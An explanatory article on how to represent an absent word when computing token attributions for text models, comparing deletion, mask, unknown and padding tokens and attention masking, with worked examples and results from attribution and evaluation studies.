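# How to represent an absent word or token when explaining text models

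## Why explaining a text model requires an absent word

Token attribution explains a text model's output by scoring how much each token of the input (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) contributed to it. To get these scores, many attribution methods run the model on the text, run it again on a version in which some token is treated as absent, and take the change in output as that token's contribution. The second run needs a rule for producing the altered input, known as a removal option, which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call a Replace function in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Researchers use several removal options, and the scores depend on which one they pick.

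Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is thin" a probability of 0.90 of being positive. To judge how much of that is due to "superb", one would like to know what the classifier outputs for the same sentence without the word, but a text model has no input that means "no word here". Deleting the word leaves "The acting is but the plot is thin", which is ungrammatical and moves every later word one place to the left. Replacing it with a special symbol keeps the other words in place but adds a symbol no reviewer would type. An arbitrary word could also fill the gap ("The acting is carpet but the plot is thin"), or one can leave the text alone and intervene inside the model. The classifier returns a probability in all four cases.

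One difficulty is that "without the word" is ambiguous. It could mean that the reviewer never praised the acting, or that the reviewer wrote a word there and a smudge covers it. In the second case, the "but" still suggests that the hidden word was praise. Deleting the word comes closer to the first meaning, and replacing it with a mask token comes closer to the second. Someone asking for an explanation could reasonably want either.

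### Why a table is easier than a text

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that simulate removing parts of the input. They define each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They liken the underlying logic to Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with a case where it is absent and everything else is the same. Keeping everything else the same is difficult with text.

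A model might predict a patient's risk of disease from a table with columns for age, weight and blood pressure. To remove age, one can fill the cell with the average age, or with the ages of many other patients in turn and average the predictions. The cell then always holds a possible age, and the averaged prediction is roughly what one would predict for the patient without knowing their age. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the attribution method SHAP, justifies such averaging on the grounds that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Covert and colleagues argue that the only kind of averaging consistent with the axioms of probability is over the values that the missing feature tends to take given the remaining features.

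A text has no columns, so an average value for the fourth position means nothing when that position holds "superb" in one review, "the" in another and a comma in a third. One can instead average the classifier's predictions over plausible words for the gap, proposed by a language model. Hase and colleagues test this option, among others, and call it marginalization. It takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to run on many candidates. The likely words for the gap in "The acting is … but the plot is thin" are also mostly words of praise, so the averaged prediction will probably stay close to 0.90 and "superb" will get a low score, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. The score is a fair measure of what the word adds to its context, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

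Older text classifiers mostly did not have this problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains, among other models, a support vector machine whose input was the individual words of a newsgroup post, without their order. Any post lacks most of the vocabulary, so absence is the most common input value for a model of this type. The problem arose with models that take in an ordered sequence in which every position holds some token.

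### From text to output

Most current text models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A removal option can act at several stages of a transformer's computation.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model of the same name, which much of the research on removal options has used. The model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its tokenizer also puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and uses another, [SEP], as a separator. Removing one word can mean removing several tokens, because a tokenizer may split a word. In an example from the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the word "Krusty" becomes two tokens, "Kr" and "usty".

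The model then replaces each number by an embedding, a vector that it learned in training (768 numbers long in the smaller of the two main BERT models). To this it adds a second vector that encodes the position. The addition is necessary because attention, the next step, is by itself indifferent to word order. BERT adds a third vector as well, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two texts in the input. What enters the first layer at each position is therefore a sum:

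input(i) = token embedding(i) + position embedding(i) + segment embedding(i)

Next come the attention layers (twelve in the smaller BERT), in which the positions exchange information. Each position i computes a query vector q(i), a key vector k(i) and a value vector v(i). The match between the query of position i and the key of position j gives a score, s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values:

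weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · v(j)

Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the token at each position contributes something to every position that can attend to it. To exclude a position, one sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight is then exactly zero, and the weights of the remaining positions add up to one. Vaswani and colleagues did this in their model's decoder to keep each position from attending to later ones.

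After its last layer, an encoder classifier such as BERT computes a probability for each label from the final vector at [CLS]. A decoder-only model, which generates text, instead computes a probability for each item in its vocabulary being the next token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that this makes it a classifier too, with a very large number of classes. Given the input "Is this the Krusty Krab?", the model in that post assigned about 36% to "No". We can ask how each input token affected this 36%, just as we can for the 0.90 for "positive".

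There are four places to make a word absent. One can edit the text, by deleting the word or replacing it with another. One can keep the token's position but change its ID, for instance to that of the mask token. One can overwrite the token embedding with zeros after tokenization, which in BERT leaves the position and segment vectors in place. Or one can leave the input unchanged and block attention to the word's position.

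### Scores that depend on a removal

Leave-one-out is the simplest attribution built on removal. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x. Then

leave-one-out(i) = f(x) − f(x with token i removed)

Suppose deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.35, while replacing the word with a mask token lowers the probability to 0.60. The word then scores 0.55 under deletion and 0.30 under masking. Both subtractions are correct, and the formula doesn't determine which score to prefer.

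Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned the idea into a general method for neural networks. They scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. They scored single dimensions of a word's vector the same way, erasing them by setting them to zero. They scored words in recurrent networks, and in the best of these "masterpiece" was the most important word in movie reviews. Some words scored below zero, which means that the model did better without them. For example, erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" helped the network recognise the sentence as positive. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision.

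Other methods routinely remove many tokens at once. LIME (Ribeiro et al.) removes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present, giving more weight to texts close to the original. Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, add a token to many different subsets of the other tokens and average the changes in output. The altered inputs therefore range from nearly complete texts to nearly empty ones, and the removal option's effect on a text is repeated many times in the emptier ones.

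The same dependence turns up when researchers evaluate explanations. A rationale is a subset of the tokens offered as the evidence for a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, proposed two measures of whether the model really relied on it:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the rationale removed)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing the real evidence should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, because the real evidence should support the prediction by itself. In the example, suppose the rationale is "acting" and "superb", and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when both words are removed and to 0.85 when only they are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, so the rationale scores well on both. A bad rationale, "plot" and "thin", might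 give a probability of 0.97 when removed and 0.10 when kept alone. Its comprehensiveness is −0.07, which is negative because the model became more confident without the supposed evidence, and its sufficiency is 0.80.

Sufficiency removes seven of the sentence's nine words, while comprehensiveness removes only two. For sufficiency, the model's input is either the fragment "acting superb" or, with mask tokens, those two words among seven masks. Sufficiency on short rationales therefore depends largely on how the model treats whatever stands in for the absent words.

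When a method scores every token instead of selecting a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. For a BERT-based classifier of movie reviews, ranking tokens by LIME gave a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. Researchers judge methods by differences of this size, so a removal option can matter even if it shifts the scores only slightly.

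### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

We can learn about the missing word from the model's output on the altered input only if that output isn't mainly caused by the input being unusual. An input unlike those the model was trained on is out-of-distribution, and a model's behaviour on such inputs can be rather arbitrary. BERT and similar models are trained twice on different data, first in pretraining and then in fine-tuning, so we have to specify which training data we mean when we call an input out-of-distribution.

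In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the token positions at random and trained the model to predict the original tokens there. They put the mask token in 80% of the chosen positions, put a random token in another 10%, and left the rest unchanged, so about 12% of all positions held a mask token and about 1.5% held a random one. In fine-tuning, training continues on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews with their sentiment, and no tokens are masked or replaced. The mask token is therefore common in pretraining but absent from the task that an explanation is usually about. Devlin and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch, and to reduce it they did not always use the mask token in pretraining.

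Hase and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution of the training data or, for a fine-tuned model, of the fine-tuning data. By this standard, an input containing the mask token is out-of-distribution for an ordinary sentiment classifier. In their extreme example, someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains its judgments by masking the word. Every explanation then subtracts the same output, the one the model gives for a lone mask token. No training example taught the model what that output should be, so it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

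Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that fine-tuning trains the unknown token, which stands for anything outside the vocabulary. The token replaces unknown words in the fine-tuning text, and a training technique called word dropout also substitutes it for random words.

An input can also be unfamiliar when all of its tokens are familiar. "The acting is but the plot is thin" uses common words, but hardly anyone would write them in that order. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and how much of it each option causes is an empirical question. Hase and colleagues tested this by comparing five options.

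The table shows what the main options do to the input. "Positions survive" means that the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

| Removal option | What it changes | What the model has at the removed position | Length survives? | Positions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The text | Nothing; the next token moves up | No | No, every later token shifts |
| Mask token | The token number | The embedding of [MASK] | Yes | Yes |
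| Unknown token | The token number | The embedding for words outside the vocabulary | Yes | Yes |
| Padding token | The token number | The embedding of a filler item, normally hidden from attention | Yes | Yes |
| Attention masking | The attention weights | The original token, which no other position can read | Yes | Yes |
| Zero embedding | The token embedding | The position vector (in BERT also the segment vector) without any token | Yes | Yes |
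| Random replacement | The text or the token number | An unrelated word | Yes, if it has as many tokens as the original | Yes, on the same condition |

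## Deleting the word and closing the gap

The most literal way to remove a word is to delete it, either by cutting it from the text and tokenizing what remains, or by tokenizing the original text and dropping the word's tokens from the list. The two methods usually but not always give the model the same input. The text masker in the SHAP software, which produces altered inputs, can return either a string (the default) or a list of token numbers.

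### Tokenizing again

BERT's tokenizer discards the spaces and splits every word separately, so deleting a whole word doesn't change its neighbours' tokens. Many generative models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from single bytes by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) point out that these tokens do not cross spaces, so a word between two spaces always gets the same tokens.

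The first word of a text is an exception. Tokenizers of this kind often treat a space as part of the word that follows it, and the first word has no space in front. In Hugging Face's documentation for its GPT-2 tokenizer, "Hello world" becomes the numbers 15496 and 995, but with a leading space it becomes 18435 and 995.

The tokenizer may also split the first word of a text differently. In *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently*, a programmer, andrea, noticed that the tokenizer of the language model BART keeps "Thames" whole in "We are in London. Thames is a river" but splits it into "Th" and "ames" at the start of a text. Suppose we want to remove "The" from "The Thames is a river". In the table, ␣ marks a space that belongs to the token after it.

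| Input | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The, ␣Thames, ␣is, ␣a, ␣river | 5 |
| "The" deleted from the text | Th, ames, ␣is, ␣a, ␣river | 5 |
| "The" deleted from the token sequence | ␣Thames, ␣is, ␣a, ␣river | 4 |

Deleting "The" from the text still leaves five tokens, because "Thames" is now split into "Th" and "ames". The score for "The" therefore includes any effect of this split on the model's output. Deleting "The" from the token sequence avoids the split, but the input then starts with a token that normally occurs inside a text. The forum thread *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words* explains that these models learn from texts whose first word has no space before it, so the input with the split is probably the more familiar of the two.

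Deleting only part of a word causes more trouble. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Deleting the middle token leaves "un" and "able", although the tokenizer would normally use a single token for "unable". Deleting the same letters from the text produces that single token, so the model receives a word that was not in the original text. The same letters can also get a different token depending on their position in a word, which Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, count among the faults of current tokenizers. It is safer to delete all the tokens of a word together.

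Models vary a good deal in how well they handle unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues cut whole prompts into random smaller tokens that the tokenizer would never choose, and ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages. On average, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

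Deleting one word changes, at most, how a neighbouring word is split into tokens, so it should do far less harm than this. Models without instruction tuning call for more caution, since Zheng and colleagues found that they produced garbled text when given prompts split into single characters.

### What moves when the gap closes

If every word of "The acting is superb but the plot is thin" is one token, BERT puts [CLS] at position 0, "superb" at 4 and "thin" at 9. Deleting "superb" moves "thin" to position 8, so its input vector includes the vector for position 8 instead of position 9. The same shift happens to every word after the deleted one. Deleting "superb" changes the input vectors of five other words, deleting "The" changes those of all eight remaining words, and deleting "thin" changes none.

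Deleting an early word disturbs the input more than deleting a late one, because every word after the gap moves up one place. This shift is probably a small disturbance, since most phrases appear at many different positions in the training data. Many newer models, including the Llama family, encode the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. In these models, closing the gap shortens only the distances between words on opposite sides of it.

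That shrinkage happens in BERT too. "Acting" and "plot" were five places apart and are now four apart, and "is" and "but" have become neighbours. The attention weights also have to add up to one without the deleted word. If position i gave the deleted position r some weight, and all other scores stayed the same, the remaining weights would grow in proportion:

new weight(i, j) = weight(i, j) / (1 − weight(i, r))

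Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, give an example from a sentence in which "is" stands between "metric" and "amazing". The attention from "metric" to "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when they deleted "is", but only to 0.08 when they replaced it with the unknown token. They attribute the larger rise to the two words becoming neighbours. By the formula, rescaling alone would explain the rise to 0.12 only if about 42% of the attention from "metric" had gone to "is". That is possible, but the small change with the unknown token fits their explanation better.

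This is a single example, though, and it concerns attention between two remaining words, whereas attribution measures effects on the model's output. We would also expect removing a word to change attention somewhat. But deletion mixes this effect with that of moving the other words, which hiding the token in place would avoid.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest. Deleting a word from a longer text and tokenizing again therefore adds a previously cut-off token to the end of the input.

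### When the shorter sentence is fluent

Deleting "superb" leaves a sentence that hardly anyone would write, but deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good", which is fluent, common and opposite in meaning. If a classifier gives the original a 0.95 probability of being negative and the shortened version 0.03, leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.92.

0.92 seems a fair measure of what "not" does in this sentence, but it is a bad guide to what the classifier would output if it had no information about that word. A reader who finds a smudge between "is" and "good" can't tell whether it covers "not" or "very", and so would be unsure whether the review is positive. Deletion doesn't produce this uncertainty, because "The film is good" is clearly positive. A test for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't catch the problem either, because the shortened sentence is an ordinary review.

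Methods that delete several words at once spread the problem to other words. Some of LIME's altered texts will contain "good" without "not", and the classifier will label them positive with high confidence. These outputs then affect the score of "good", even though the original review contains no praise for the film.

### The cost of losing one word, or half of them

Deletion still has practical advantages. It requires no access to the model's internals, or even to the tokenizer if words are deleted directly from the text, so it works on a model that is only available through an online service. It also adds no symbol whose meaning to the model would need to be investigated.

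Deleting a single word also rarely changes the predicted label. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured this for BERT classifiers on three datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), e-SNLI (pairs of sentences whose logical relation the classifier judges) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). The paper also tested filling the gap with a plausible word chosen by BERT, and deleting about half of the words at random, as LIME does. The last three columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

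| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on full texts | One token deleted | One token replaced by BERT | About half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 | 2.20 | 16.38 |
| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 | 4.86 | 25.74 |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 | 0.24 | 17.85 |

In the long MultiRC texts, deleting a token lowers performance by about one point. Even in the short texts, deletion lowers it by at most 1.3 points more than a fluent replacement does. The comparison makes replacement look somewhat better than it should, because BERT's best guess was the original word about 49 to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. Part of the drop from deletion also reflects correct behavior by the classifier, since a review should get a different label when its "not" is deleted.

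Mylonas and colleagues argue that deleting words produces out-of-distribution texts, which greatly hinders a transformer. The results from Pham and colleagues do not support this when a single word is deleted, but they are consistent with it when half the words are deleted and accuracy falls by 16 to 26 points. Some of that fall must come from the loss of real evidence, and accuracy alone cannot show how much.

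Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the label and accuracy stay the same, but the word's leave-one-out score is 0.30. Some of that score could be due to the broken grammar or the shifted positions. The small losses in the table show that deleting one word seldom causes a misclassification, but they don't show that the attribution scores are right. An evaluation that itself deletes words can't settle this either, because such evaluations favour attributions computed by deletion, as Pham and colleagues found.

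### Deleting until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied repeated deletion. Their procedure, input reduction, scores every word by leave-one-out, deletes the lowest-scoring word, then rescores the rest and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One would expect the important words to be left at the end. To save computation, they estimated the scores from gradients, which they reported selected the same words as actual deletion. They also searched over several orders of deletion to find the shortest remaining input.

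They applied this to pre-BERT models for three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence, and left the rest of the input unchanged. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on VQA. For example, when the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

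People answered much less accurately when they saw only such remnants. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and showed crowd workers either the full or the shortened version. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 80.58 for full questions and 31.72 for remnants. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. When other workers chose between a remnant and an equally short random selection of words from the same input, they split roughly evenly on most tasks.

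Reducing a question to a remnant can go wrong at the first deletion. In one example, a passage said where two football teams had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word scored as least important to the model was "Broncos". Deleting it hardly changed the model's confidence, even though nobody can tell which team the question is about without it. The importance scores were also unstable. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

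Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, since no one had trained them to be unsure about fragments. When the researchers trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on the remnants, accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The average SQuAD remnant grew to 4.97 words, and one question's remnant changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

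Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt that overconfidence fully explains the short remnants. They repeated the procedure with two pretrained transformers, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets. Earlier work had found that pretrained models estimate their own uncertainty better, so their remnants should have been longer if overconfidence were the full explanation. But the remnants still averaged only one to three tokens, and in 85% of the SQuAD cases BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question.

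But models trained from different random starting points arrived at similar remnants, and a model trained on one dataset did much better on remnants from another dataset than on random fragments of the same length. Training against the remnants made them easier for people to understand, but lowered F1 on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 2.7 points. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the remnants may contain signals useful to a model even though people can't read them.

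Their most common remnant on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%, so the passage alone often seems to settle the answer. In those cases, a low score for every word of the question could be accurate, even if it looks odd. In other cases, like the Broncos example, the model may respond to a fragment as if it were a complete question. Either could produce a high probability after many deletions, so a high probability is weak evidence that the remaining words are the ones that matter.

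### Deleting whole sentences

Deleting a whole sentence disrupts a text less than deleting the same number of scattered words. The remaining sentences are still grammatical, and the order of the words and the distances between them stay the same within each sentence. A "not" disappears along with the statement it negates. The shorter text also resembles something a person could have written, unlike a random half of the words in a review.

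Deleting a whole sentence, however, shifts later words further than deleting a single word does. The film reviews that Mylonas and colleagues used averaged 388 tokens and 18.7 sentences, so deleting one sentence moves everything after it by about 21 places. If the classifier was trained on reviews of many lengths, this shift should matter less than a sentence with a word missing. Leave-one-out also needs less computation, with about 19 altered inputs per review instead of 388.

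Sentences depend on one another. If "The plot is thin" is deleted, the "it" in a following "It also drags" loses its referent, and the model may attach the complaint to whatever came before. The tokenizer can still re-split a word at the edge of the deletion, as with "Thames" when "We are in London" is deleted. A sentence score also doesn't show which word was responsible, so it is no use for a one-sentence review like "The acting is superb but the plot is thin".

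## Putting a mask, unknown or padding token in its place

Replacing a word with a special token avoids the shifts that deletion causes. In "The acting is [MASK] but the plot is thin", every remaining word keeps its place. But the model still processes the embedding of [MASK] at position 4 as it would a word's, and every other position gives it some weight.

The leave-one-out score of "superb" therefore compares "superb" with [MASK], and includes any effect that [MASK] itself has on the output. A symbol would work as a blank only if the model had learned in training to treat it as one, and models learn quite different things about [MASK], [UNK] and [PAD].

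When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, each piece must be replaced with its own token to keep the input the same length. The model's input then doesn't show whether two masks replaced one long word or two short ones.

### What pretraining taught BERT about [MASK]

Devlin and colleagues put [MASK] at about 12% of the positions in BERT's pretraining texts, making it more frequent there than any English word ("the" accounts for roughly 6% of ordinary text). BERT was trained to predict from the context which word belonged at each of these positions. It therefore learned to treat [MASK] as a hidden word rather than an absent one.

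BERT also learned to summarise texts that contain masks in a single vector, the final one at [CLS]. Its second pretraining task used this vector to predict whether the second of two passages really followed the first, and the inputs contained the same masks.

Fine-tuning then trains a new output layer together with all the other weights. The fine-tuning texts don't contain [MASK], so its embedding stays almost the same as after pretraining. The layers that process the embedding do change, but they are not trained on inputs that contain it during fine-tuning. They probably keep much of their earlier behaviour, since fine-tuning is short. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data for the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

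The number of masks also affects how closely an altered input resembles the pretraining data. Masking one of the example's nine words hides 11% of them, which is close to the usual share in pretraining. If only "acting" and "superb" remain, as in a test of sufficiency, 78% of the words are masks, and BERT's pretraining included no texts with so many.

### Three opinions about the mask token

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left [MASK] out of their comparison of removal options. They considered it obvious that the token would be out-of-distribution, because it never appears in the training data of the classifiers they explain. Their own method, marginalization, averages over plausible words. They found these words by using [MASK] in a separate pretrained BERT, where the token marks a word to be predicted.

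The objection is strongest for two of the classifiers that Kim and colleagues explained, a convolutional and a recurrent network, because neither went through BERT's pretraining. It applies to a fine-tuned BERT only if fine-tuning alone counts as training, since BERT's pretraining includes [MASK]. Kim and colleagues also did not test the behaviour that the objection predicts. When Hase and colleagues later did, [MASK] was one of the two options that lowered accuracy least.

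Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers [MASK] precisely because it was trained. He argues that its embedding should ideally be as close to one word as to any other, since the token replaced random words in pretraining. Padding was not trained this way, so its embedding could happen to lie near a particular word.

Enguehard is right that [MASK] has been used in place of all kinds of words, but that doesn't mean its embedding is equally far from all of them. The pretraining task rewards correct predictions and doesn't constrain distances. Pretraining does teach the model how to respond to [MASK], which seems a better reason for choosing it than a neutral location would be, but the response it teaches is to infer a word.

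Mylonas and colleagues argue that a model trained to replace [MASK] with a fitting word will produce scores that are too low, and they recommend the unknown token instead. For example, if "superb" is masked and the classifier guesses from the word "but" elsewhere in the sentence that the hidden word was praise, some of the effect of "superb" remains.

As with marginalization, the low score is an error only if the explanation is meant to show how much the classifier relied on the word itself. Mylonas and colleagues don't measure how far the scores fall, and their example of how attention changes compares [UNK] with deletion, not with [MASK].

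[UNK] may not prevent the inference either. During pretraining, BERT also had to predict the original token where a random one had replaced it, so it learned that an ordinary-looking token can be wrong and that the context may be more reliable. It could also use the context to infer the word behind an unexpected [UNK], though presumably less readily than with a symbol that always marks a hidden word.

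Kim and colleagues worry about the opposite error. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so an unfamiliar symbol lowers the probability by itself and makes the removed token look too important. Both errors could occur in the same sentence, so subtracting a constant from all the scores would not correct them. In a review, for example, a comma might score too high because the mask is unfamiliar, and "superb" too low because the model can infer it from the neighbouring words.

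### A classifier for single words

In the thought experiment of Hase and colleagues, BERT learns to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary, and every explanation compares a word with a lone [MASK]. Let c be the probability of "positive" that the classifier gives to the lone mask. Then

score of a word judged positive = f(word) − c

score of a word judged negative = f(word) − (1 − c)

Here f(word) is again the probability of the predicted class. The training loss has a term for each dictionary word but none for [MASK], so training doesn't penalise any value of c. Two training runs with different random starting weights could agree on every dictionary word, but one could end with c = 0.50 and the other with c = 0.90.

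| Word | Prediction in both runs | Score if c = 0.50 | Score if c = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive, 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| decent | positive, 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| awful | negative, 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

"Superb" scores higher than "decent" in both runs, because both scores fall by the same amount. But although the two classifiers treat "superb", "decent" and "awful" identically, "decent" changes from evidence for the prediction to evidence against it, and "awful" goes from about as important as "superb" to eleven times as important.

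Some critics of removal methods say that when a model's confidence falls on an unfamiliar input, one can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliarity caused the fall. Hase and colleagues reject this for a single trained model, because replacing the token caused the fall. They object instead that people expect an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence, but when the input is unfamiliar, the explanation partly reflects random starting weights and settings that nobody meant to explain. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

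Their remedy is to include altered inputs in training, with the labels of the original texts. In the dictionary example, this means adding a copy of every entry in which [MASK] replaces the word. If 60% of the entries are positive, the average loss on the copies is

loss(c) = −0.6 · log(c) − 0.4 · log(1 − c)

which is smallest at c = 0.60. The data now determine c, and it has a sensible meaning: the probability of "positive" for someone who knows the make-up of the dictionary but not the word. The scores become 0.38 for "superb", 0.10 for "decent" and 0.59 for "awful". The drawback is that they belong to a retrained classifier, which is no help to someone who has to explain one that is already in use.

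When only a few words in a sentence are masked, the remaining words are familiar to the model and limit how arbitrary its output can be. The output can become more arbitrary as more words are masked, and an ordinary fine-tuned classifier has had no training on a text made up only of masks. This affects every set of Shapley values, because they add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for a text with everything removed. If the review gets 0.90 and nine masks in a row get 0.50, the scores of its nine words sum to 0.40. If the nine masks get 0.85, the scores sum to only 0.05.

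### The unknown token

The unknown token dates from models whose vocabulary consisted of whole words. The vocabulary might contain the 20,000 most frequent words in the training data, with [UNK] replacing any other word. Text often contains rare names and misspellings, so the model saw [UNK] frequently and in many contexts. The model learned to treat [UNK] as "some word or other", which is close to what we need for an explanation. Word dropout makes the model see [UNK] even more often during training.

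Subword vocabularies have made the unknown token rare. BERT's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into pieces from its vocabulary, down to single characters if necessary, and uses [UNK] mainly when a word contains a character missing from the vocabulary, such as an uncommon symbol or emoji. A set of English film reviews may contain hardly any such words, so fine-tuning without word dropout may teach a BERT classifier almost nothing about [UNK]. The classifier then relies on what it learned in pretraining, where the token probably stood for uncommon characters more often than for ordinary words like "superb".

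Tokenizers that build their vocabulary from bytes can represent any text, so they never need an unknown token. RoBERTa still has one in its vocabulary, but ordinary text never produces it. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer uses the end-of-text token as its unknown token. Replacing a word with the unknown token can therefore mean using a token that is common in the model's training data, rare in it, absent from it, or used there with another meaning.

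Kim and colleagues compared attributions based on [UNK] with attributions based on [PAD] and with their own averaging method. On 700 film-review sentences, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens one by one with words proposed by BERT, until they had replaced 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability. A smaller area means that the method found the important tokens sooner. Padding got 0.5284, the unknown token 0.5170 and averaging 0.4972. The test is biased towards averaging, which also draws its words from BERT, but it has no obvious bias between [UNK] and [PAD], and [UNK] did slightly better. The comparison did not include [MASK].

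### Padding that the model skips and padding that it reads

Padding makes all the texts in a batch the same length so that a computer can process them together. If one review has 9 tokens and another has 20, the shorter one gets 11 padding tokens at the end. The software normally also passes the model an attention mask, a list with a one for each real token and a zero for each padding token. The padding tokens then get an attention weight of zero, so the padding token's vector doesn't affect the output.

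The padding token's vector normally makes no difference to the output, so training normally leaves it unchanged. It may keep its random starting values, or it may be all zeros. In PyTorch, the software library behind many of these models, a programmer can declare one token number to be padding, and its vector then starts at zero and isn't updated during training. BERT may be a partial exception. If the random tokens in its pretraining came from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens, each token would have been inserted at about one position in two million, so [PAD] would occasionally have appeared where it could affect the output.

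The effect of replacing "superb" with [PAD] depends on the attention mask. If the mask is zero at that position, no other position can attend to it, so the replacement amounts to attention masking. If the mask is one, the model computes a key and a value from a vector that it has had little or no training to interpret. Other positions may then give the symbol a lot of attention or hardly any, because training didn't determine how much it should get.

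Kim and colleagues give an example of visible padding. A classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a probability of 0.979. When [PAD] replaced the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890. Kim and colleagues score a token by the difference in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), before and after the replacement. The odds fell from roughly 47:1 to 8:1, so the comma scores about 2.5. It is hard to believe that the comma was this important to the judgment.

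In 500 explanations, the words that human annotators had marked as neutral had a mean score of 0.175 with padding and 0.053 with averaging. Some of this gap arises because a language model can easily restore a comma or a "to", so averaging gives these tokens a low score however the classifier uses them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.175 is error caused by padding.

Enguehard describes a related risk that the padding embedding could lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning. Replacing "superb" with padding would then be much like replacing it with that word. He calls the padding embedding untrained and also gives it as a row of zeros, and the risk exists in either case. Comparing a model's padding vector with its word vectors would show whether it has this problem, but the model may still respond strangely to a padding vector that is close to none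 of them.

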